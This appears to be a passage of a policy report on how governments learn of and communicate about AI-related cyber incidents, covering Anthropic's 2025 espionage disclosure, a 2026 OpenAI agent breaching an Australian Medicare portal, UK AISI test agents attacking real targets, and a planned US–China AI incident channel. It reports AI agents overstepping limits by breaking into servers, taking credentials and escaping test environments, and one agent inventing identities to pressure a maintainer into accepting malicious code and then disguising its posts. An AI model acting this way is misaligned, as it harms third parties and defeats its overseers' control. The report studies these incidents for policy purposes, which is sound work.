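| December 17 | Graham tells Congress how Anthropic identified the group |

Anthropic gives no separate dates for when it warned the affected organisations and when it contacted the authorities, so either may have come first. It also shared technical details with other AI companies with which it has agreements to exchange threat information.

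Graham confirmed in testimony that the US government received information, but did not say which agency received it or on what day. Representative Josh Brecheen, who wanted to thank the officials involved, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company. Graham was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Another member asked what the department could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing such information. A law that protects American companies from liability when they share it was due to expire six weeks after the hearing.

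Other governments also had a stake, because Graham's written statement describes the targets as systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic has not said whether it warned the foreign agencies itself or left that to Washington. A warning from Washington would have been a diplomatic message from the start, whereas one from the company might have gone to an agency's security staff, who could remove the intruders but might not think to tell their foreign ministry.

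About two months passed between detection and publication. Anthropic probably spent some of that time on analysis, and the delay may have helped victims secure their networks before the campaign became public. After Anthropic's initial response, any government that wanted to approach Beijing privately had about seven weeks to do so before publication.

### A press conference instead of a hotline

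No government is publicly known to have used that time to raise the campaign with Beijing through a crisis channel. Neither Graham nor the members of Congress at the hearing mentioned any such contact, though a private exchange might have left no trace. The case was serious enough to justify contact. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) classes AI-assisted state espionage as an incident that requires international coordination.

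A Bloomberg reporter put the accusation to Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian at a press conference on November 14. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), the reporter described an espionage campaign "against" Anthropic, though the hackers had used Anthropic's product against other organisations. Lin replied, "I'm not familiar with the specifics you mentioned", called the accusation groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and rejects smears "under the pretext of cybersecurity".

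Lin may well have been unfamiliar with the details, since the report was a day old. It named no victims and gave no server addresses, so a Chinese official who wanted to investigate would have had little to start from. Press coverage would not have helped much. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* said in a subheading that Claude Code had "infiltrated 30 organizations", when most of the attempts had failed.

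The same article quotes Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, who called the attribution "unfounded speculation." Liu told the United States to stop using cybersecurity to smear China, although it was Anthropic that had made the accusation.

Beijing responds in much the same way when the accusation comes from governments. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a multinational advisory on Chinese hacking by saying that China opposes hacking and the political use of disinformation. A year later, American intelligence agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American AI models on an industrial scale. The ministry told Washington to stop its "unfounded accusations and smears", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded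 accusations and smears*. Such similar replies don't help in judging whether Anthropic was right.

### The evidence that outsiders could not see

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* attributes this criticism to Kevin Beaumont and quotes Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Graham later testified that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners. That may have helped the partners, but it did not let anyone else check the company's account.

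Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He also refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", as quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the December hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live network. The study weakens Tentler's second doubt and makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, though it does not confirm what happened in September.

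Other experts accepted the account but thought the word "autonomous" was an exaggeration. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that both Anthropic and outside specialists said effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute made a similar point in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since humans made the main decisions according to Anthropic's own report.

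The attribution matters more for relations between states, and the November report did not explain how the company had identified the hackers. Graham gave three grounds in December:

- technical evidence from the network that the hackers used to hide where they were;
- an overlap between the victims and known targets of the Chinese state;
- working patterns that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

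The working patterns are the easiest to fake, and office hours alone would also fit people elsewhere in the same time zone. The holidays are more specific, but China's long autumn holiday began on October 1, after the ten-day response. Anthropic presumably also looked at activity outside the weeks it has described. The network evidence could be the strongest of the three, but Anthropic has not published it.

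Anthropic also had interests of its own. It wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, and Graham used the campaign to argue for this before Congress. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate. On the other hand, few companies would want to announce that a foreign state's hackers had found their product very useful.

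### A company with evidence about a state

Companies had accused China of hacking before, as Mandiant did in 2013. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the hearing that Google had spoken openly after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Microsoft and OpenAI had also reported that states were using AI tools in their operations, according to The Star.

Google had been a victim, and Mandiant worked from the traces that hackers left behind. Anthropic, by contrast, ran the system that did most of the hacking, so its logs would show much of the operation from the attackers' side, including the targets they named and the steps they approved. The logs might also help establish the motive, which FireEye could not do. How the operators had Claude sort the stolen data could show what they were looking for, and so whether the theft broke China's 2015 promise on commercial espionage.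 A government that wanted to raise this with Beijing would first have to get the logs from Anthropic, then decide how much of them to show the state it suspected.

Even complete logs would leave gaps, because Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. It found signs that they had passed their access to other teams, who may have used different tools.

Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts without asking Beijing for anything, and faster than any crisis channel could have acted. But it could not close the backdoors already in victims' networks or order the other teams to stop. The victims could close the backdoors, but only whoever commanded the teams could call them off. If that was the Chinese government, a private message to Beijing would still have had a purpose after the ban.

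Anthropic also chose when to publish. Governments often time such accusations to suit their wider relations. It is not known whether Anthropic consulted the administration about the date. Because the accusation came from a company, the US government did not have to defend it or follow it up, and the two governments could continue their relations as before.

Companies are likely to face this choice more often. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026, and Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists the report with 37 of the company's labels for groups. The labels do not show which of the groups, if any, work for a state.

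Congress reacted more strongly than the administration. On November 26, 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in its letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a newspaper. At the hearing, held within five weeks of Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country", and argued that Washington should therefore not sell China advanced chips. The chairman, Andy Ogles, called the campaign an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Anthropic had reported espionage in several countries and had not named any victims, though some of the technology companies on the target list may have been American.

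## The AI agent that breached an Australian government portal in 2026

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins. On June 19, 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without being asked to. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which was training and testing an experimental model without all the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

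OpenAI meant the model to answer from published figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between four and five in the morning, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read source code and system settings, listed files and wrote a small test file while still looking for the skin medicine figure.

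*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account, which also covers three other Australian bodies. At Victoria's health department, for instance, agents used an access key that somebody had left exposed. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had opened anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and not strongly protected, but he was worried that the agent had bypassed the protections without being asked to.

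### Ninety-seven days

| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
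| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| September 29 | OpenAI apologises |
| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, dates the breach to July 18. This is probably an error for June 18, which was still the date in the United States when the breach occurred.

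OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its earlier runs after another incident. In July, two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share code. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The company then reviewed billions of earlier runs and found the Australian activity. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the Hugging Face case. Neither the directorate nor OpenAI knew at the time that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

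After recording the breach, OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Australia. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, by September 7 it had also confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, but only after Reuters reported it. The email to Services Australia went out within days. Bad publicity may have led OpenAI to send it sooner, but the timing alone is not enough evidence to say so.

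The email went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said somebody checks it once a day and many of the messages are hoaxes, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", so the agency treated the message as a report of one. Staff found the email on a Friday afternoon, began testing for the flaw on Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday. The Cyber Security Centre was notified the same day, according to Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. This process was sensible for handling a software flaw, but it was a slow way to tell the prime minister that an American company's agent had hacked the government.

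The first notice also seems to have been wrong about credentials (passwords and keys). OpenAI said there that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. The statement that Gibson reproduces, from less than three weeks later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An intruder with credentials may be able to come back, so a government assessing the breach would want to know this first.

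The US government does not appear to have relayed the warning or taken part in the talks that followed, although Washington and Canberra are close allies and had several ways to reach each other. The most senior conversation was between Albanese and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who were both in New York for the UN General Assembly. Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had given notice was unacceptable. Gallagher said that officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22. Government staff had also worried that the company might announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

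Albanese announced the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI sent its email after 83 days, and Australia took the other 14 to make the announcement. For roughly the first 54 days, even a perfect hotline between the two capitals would have been useless, because neither government nor OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

### What Canberra changed

The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It also ordered a rapid review, asked for advice on whether anyone had committed a crime, and wanted to know why its agencies had missed the intrusion.

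Albanese announced the results on November 10. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and aims to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune is headlined *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for incidents that agents cause. Another recommendation leads to options for a new offence of failing to prevent such an incident.

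Services Australia and the Signals Directorate both helped conduct the review, although their own performance was in question. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the review dealt honestly with the daily inbox check or the missed intrusion.

OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It tightened the network restrictions on its research models and expanded monitoring. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, defended the new measures before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*,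 2026).

A reporting law of this kind would probably have brought the Australian government a faster warning, sent to a more appropriate office. It would not help a ministry in a country without such a law, a gap that proposals for a duty to notify other states try to fill.

### When a government runs the test

A month after the Australian breach, agents being tested by the British government also attacked targets they should not have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

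In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared software. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

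| | Australian portal | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent | A private company | A government institute |
| Target | A foreign government's server | A software project and its maintainers |
| Time before the operator noticed | Up to 54 days | Up to three days |
| Who heard first from the operator | The victim's public inbox, after 83 days | GitHub, within about a week of discovery |

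The behaviour lasted from July 25 to July 28, when a security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which helped it notify the users the agent had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties and is working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. The incident became public on August 4, the date of Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute does not mention telling any foreign government, and it may have seen no reason to, since the target was a private software project.

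AISI accepts much of the responsibility. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not built monitoring to watch the tests as they ran. It concedes that it was slow to reconsider these choices as models improved. Some instructions also misled the agent into concluding that no permitted solution existed, but AISI notes that the agent misbehaved even in some runs where it had everything it needed. In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. This result makes it harder to blame the whole episode on poor test design.

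The important difference for diplomacy is that a state was running the British test, while no state was behind OpenAI's agent. If the British agent had got into a foreign ministry, that ministry's government could have called London and reached people with the logs and the authority to speak. Britain would also have found it hard to disown the act, since international law generally holds a state responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. That rule is untested for an AI agent that nobody instructed to attack.

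### Regulators go straight to the companies

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers since August 2, but some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

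These questions may produce better information than a foreign ministry would get from Washington, because the companies have the logs. But they came months after the events, and only a government whose market the companies want to keep can expect answers.

### Nobody to call at the laboratory

All crisis channels between states rest on the assumption that a government either carried out an operation or can find out who did. In June 2026 the only full record of the intrusion was held by a company in San Francisco, which had not yet read it. If Australian analysts had spotted the agent that morning and used every available contact list, the American officials who answered would, if honest, have had to say they knew nothing about it.

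OpenAI could not easily have used these channels to warn Australia either. The contact directories are open only to governments, so OpenAI could not have looked up Australia's entry in any of them. It could have told the US government and let it pass the message on, but that would have turned a company's mistake into a diplomatic communication, and officials would have decided what to include and when to send it.

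This case probably needed no diplomacy, because the countries involved are friendly. OpenAI could have phoned the Australian Cyber Security Centre, whose staff deal with intrusions every day, and Albanese might have heard within hours. Much of the September delay was caused by a badly chosen email address. However, a phone call is enough only if the victim believes the caller.

### A thought experiment: the same breach in China

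Suppose the portal had belonged to China's health ministry and Chinese analysts had noticed the intrusion first. They would have seen somebody run commands on a government server before dawn, read its source code, take credentials and write a file to test whether they could. They might have found related activity at three other public bodies. Skilled intruders behave like this when they are preparing to come back, and the analysts would have found nothing on the server about skin medicines.

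Tracing the activity to an American AI company would hardly have reassured the analysts, since OpenAI also works for the Pentagon. Beijing could have asked Washington, which would have denied involvement. The denial would have been true, but it would have sounded just like those both governments issue about operations they did order. OpenAI might have needed seven weeks to learn enough to support it. An email from the company in September that played down what the agent had taken, and that the company corrected within weeks, would have looked like a cover story.

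China would probably not have reacted drastically to a breach of a statistics portal, since governments put up with far worse intrusions. A public accusation followed by an American denial seems the most likely outcome. The danger would have been greater if the agent had strayed into the systems of a port or power company during a confrontation over Taiwan, when Chinese officials would already have been looking for signs of an attack.

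Known accidents have made an innocent explanation easier to believe. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had entered systems they should not have, and a Chinese analyst could compare the intrusion with those admissions. An intelligence service could also use them to learn how to disguise a real operation as a laboratory accident.

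## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

In late September 2026, about three months after the Australian breach, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. If Chinese analysts had caught OpenAI's agent in a health ministry portal that June, Beijing would have had no line to Washington meant for such incidents. Ten weeks after the agreement, the two governments still had not said publicly which events the channel covered or who would answer it.

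### One meeting in Geneva

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, following up on an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips. Both sides still called the tone constructive and said they wanted to continue.

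The two governments had sent different kinds of teams. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US team, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese team was led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions, so its lead diplomat's main job was managing relations with Washington. The science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator supported the Chinese team.

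*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Geneva talks stalled because of this mismatch, and recommends that both sides pair senior officials with technical experts next time. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the chip dispute would have divided the two sides whoever they sent.

Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, and the two governments mostly argued about chips and computing power.

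### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a small, weakly defended network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump" and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. In the same answer, which Geopolitechs transcribes, he said the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors".

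This is fairly good evidence that Mythos influenced Washington, but there is less evidence that it influenced Beijing. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and mentioned no particular model.

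Trump was less committed. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they wanted some, but that this was "a little hard" for countries that were competing.

In May, Bessent said the purpose was to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, which is a different task from warning another government about an accident. The escape of agents from tests at OpenAI and the British institute that summer may have changed the emphasis. On September 3, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) pointed to the growing number of incidents involving the most advanced systems. Xiao, a deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

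Reuters reported in July that the two governments would hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. Trump had said in May that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that Xi had been surprised to learn it. Such claims can make talks easier to justify at home because they suggest that the other side needs them more.

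### From Manhattan to the White House

On September 20, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xinhua's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), treated the exchange as part of the regular trade consultations.

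Trump and Xi reached a formal AI agreement at their White House summit later that week, though it was not announced immediately. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a post dated September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the presidents had finished without one. The White House published a fact sheet that included the agreement at 11:29 that night, and Xinhua confirmed it about six hours later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then listed it seventh among the summit's eight results.

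The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published the same text as the ministry, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

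| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

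Each government described the channel in one sentence, and the two sentences match except for the names. In both, the governments agree "to establish" a channel, so neither government claimed that it already existed. The Chinese list covers a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately, which suggests that the AI channel is civilian, though neither government states this in its text.

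### "SI incidents" and "AI incidents"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake", and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout.

Trump uses "superintelligence" and "AI" to mean the same thing, but most specialists use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human abilities. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders chose "superintelligence" as the term for the "emerging technologies" that the arrangement covers. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the term includes a fairly ordinary agent that has entered a hospital's network when it wasn't meant to.

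American and Russian negotiators had a similar problem with wording in 2013 and agreed on a phrase that combined language from both sides. Washington and Beijing have each kept their own terms. That probably helped them agree quickly, but whoever writes the channel's procedures will have to define "incident".

### What is public about the channel, and what is not

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found much the same gaps on November 17.

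| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident | How serious, and whether deliberate misuse counts as well as accidents |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nothing | The offices, their hours and whether they include engineers |
| How fast? | Promptly | Any deadline |
| Must the other side reply? | Nothing | Whether it has to acknowledge, investigate or help |
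| By what means? | A "direct" channel | Telephone, email or something else |

The Defense Telephone Link between the two countries' militaries at least has a written 24-hour limit for accepting or refusing a call, though China has not always answered. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

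According to Bessent, either government could warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Under the OSCE's consultation rule, by contrast, the victim raises the incident with the state it suspects. A warning from the country where the model was made would arrive before the victim had settled on a culprit, and the victim would not have to accuse anybody. It would also be more believable than a denial given after an accusation.

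The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record that its agent had been inside the Australian portal, and the US government could not have warned anyone before then. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and the Chinese government cannot monitor what a downloaded copy does in another country, such as Brazil.

The espionage campaign of 2025 does not fit Bessent's description well. The model was American, so the US government would have sent the warning to the Chinese government, even though Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the campaign. A channel for accidents need not cover such cases, but the two governments would have to agree on that in advance, and in the first hours of an incident they may not know whether it was accidental or deliberate.

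### A speech in New York and a summit in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of them. The speech added nothing about the channel beyond the September agreement.

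Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same dinner. He called for carrying out the presidents' agreements and for wider cooperation in trade, science and culture, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰网. The alert channel appears in that report only as something Bessent hoped to build with China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it. If so, they did not settle what "SI incidents" means, since that depends on how superintelligence is defined.

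Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. This goes beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. Neither version would apply to a company's AI agent that broke into a foreign server by mistake.

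It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it, and AsiaOne mentions no session. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might just mean the presidents' own meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, and the exchange produced the statement on military decisions. If the promise was that officials and experts would meet to discuss AI, there is no public sign that they did. Either way, the governments have not announced a threshold, a contact office or a test of the incident channel.

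Ten weeks is not an unusual delay for a new hotline. In 1963, Washington and Moscow took almost five months to open theirs after the Soviet Union accepted the idea. The American and Chinese militaries negotiated for years over the Defense Telephone Link, then made their first call about two months after agreeing on it. The 2015 cyber hotline took more than fourteen months, and at that pace the AI channel would open around December 2027. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

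### Why a finance minister is in charge

US Treasury Secretary Bessent got the job of negotiating the AI incident channel because the American and Chinese trade teams were already in fairly frequent and stable contact after many rounds of tariff talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the May summit, contrasts the Geneva talks, which the two sides had organised as science and technology diplomacy, with the new arrangement, in which, according to Reuters, trade negotiators mainly coordinate AI issues.

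One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He can reach their presidents. They also have a reason to keep meeting even when relations are bad, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. It also helps that a vice-premier is responsible on the Chinese side, because Chinese officials hesitate to speak to foreigners without instructions from above.

The drawback is that AI safety becomes one of many items in a commercial negotiation. The same Fudan analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade and export controls. The Miami summit will probably also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a tariff truce. If those talks went badly, either side could let the incident channel lapse to apply pressure, as Beijing has done with other dialogues. A channel between technical agencies would be less exposed to that risk, though it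 might never have got the presidents' attention.

The list of participants in the new dialogue is not public. For China, He's team has led the talks and the Foreign Ministry has made the announcements. The bodies that supported the Foreign Ministry in Geneva would be natural participants, especially the internet regulator and the industry ministry, which already collects companies' reports of flaws in their products. No US official has said which agency would handle the technical work for the Treasury.

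### Shared exposure and open rivalry

The best reason to expect the channel to work is that both countries need a way to keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Their hospitals, banks and power companies run on networks that an AI agent could enter by accident, and each government already suspects the other of hacking. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that, amid such mistrust, incidents involving AI "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Bessent's remark about misunderstanding shows that American officials share this worry. The centre also sees a common interest in preventing small groups from using AI to make biological weapons, which is close to what Bessent wanted to discuss in May.

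Both presidents have endorsed the idea, and China's government has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the Washington summit mattered, despite the lack of breakthroughs, because it created working groups that could keep disputes from growing. However, presidential support does not guarantee that the governments will use the channel in a crisis. Two presidents also set up the leaders' line in 1998, but neither government used it in the Hainan crisis three years later.

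Trump's support is also qualified. In September he agreed to the alert system but expressed reluctance about new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

Rivalry over AI gives each side a reason to keep quiet about its failures. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, the practice of training their own models on the outputs of American ones. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the summit that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

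A Chinese official deciding whether to report that a Chinese model is out of control might expect Americans to cite the report when they next argue for restrictions. An American official might worry that Beijing would use a warning about an American model to embarrass its maker or to learn how the model works. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold up even those. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, as Bessent did in New York. The summit in Shenzhen went ahead despite the new chip rules, so the chip dispute has not stopped the talks so far, though talking about a channel is easier than sending an embarrassing message over it.

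The institutions behind the channel may be a bigger weakness than the rivalry between the two countries. Neither the US Treasury nor He's trade team investigates computer intrusions, so both would depend on other agencies, which in turn depend on companies. At the congressional hearing in December 2025, Anthropic's witness could not say what the Department of Homeland Security could see of AI incidents. A warning about an American AI agent in a Chinese hospital might have to pass from the company to a security agency, then to the Treasury, to He's staff and to whichever Chinese ministry can reach the hospital. The two governments are not known to have rehearsed any part of that route.

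## Can these channels handle fast and unclear incidents?

A message about an AI incident has to arrive in time to matter, and the reply has to give the caller new information. There is little public evidence on whether most existing crisis channels meet either condition.

| Channel | Who talks | Is a reply owed? | Speed in tests or real use | Known use in an incident | AI incidents covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
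| OSCE measures 3 and 8 | Diplomats and engineers | No | Checks allow 24 or 48 hours; results not public | Contact list yes, consultation rule never | Only as computer incidents |
| US–Russia links of 2013 | Emergency teams, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, senior security officials | No public rule | Not public | Warning of October 2016 | Only as computer incidents |
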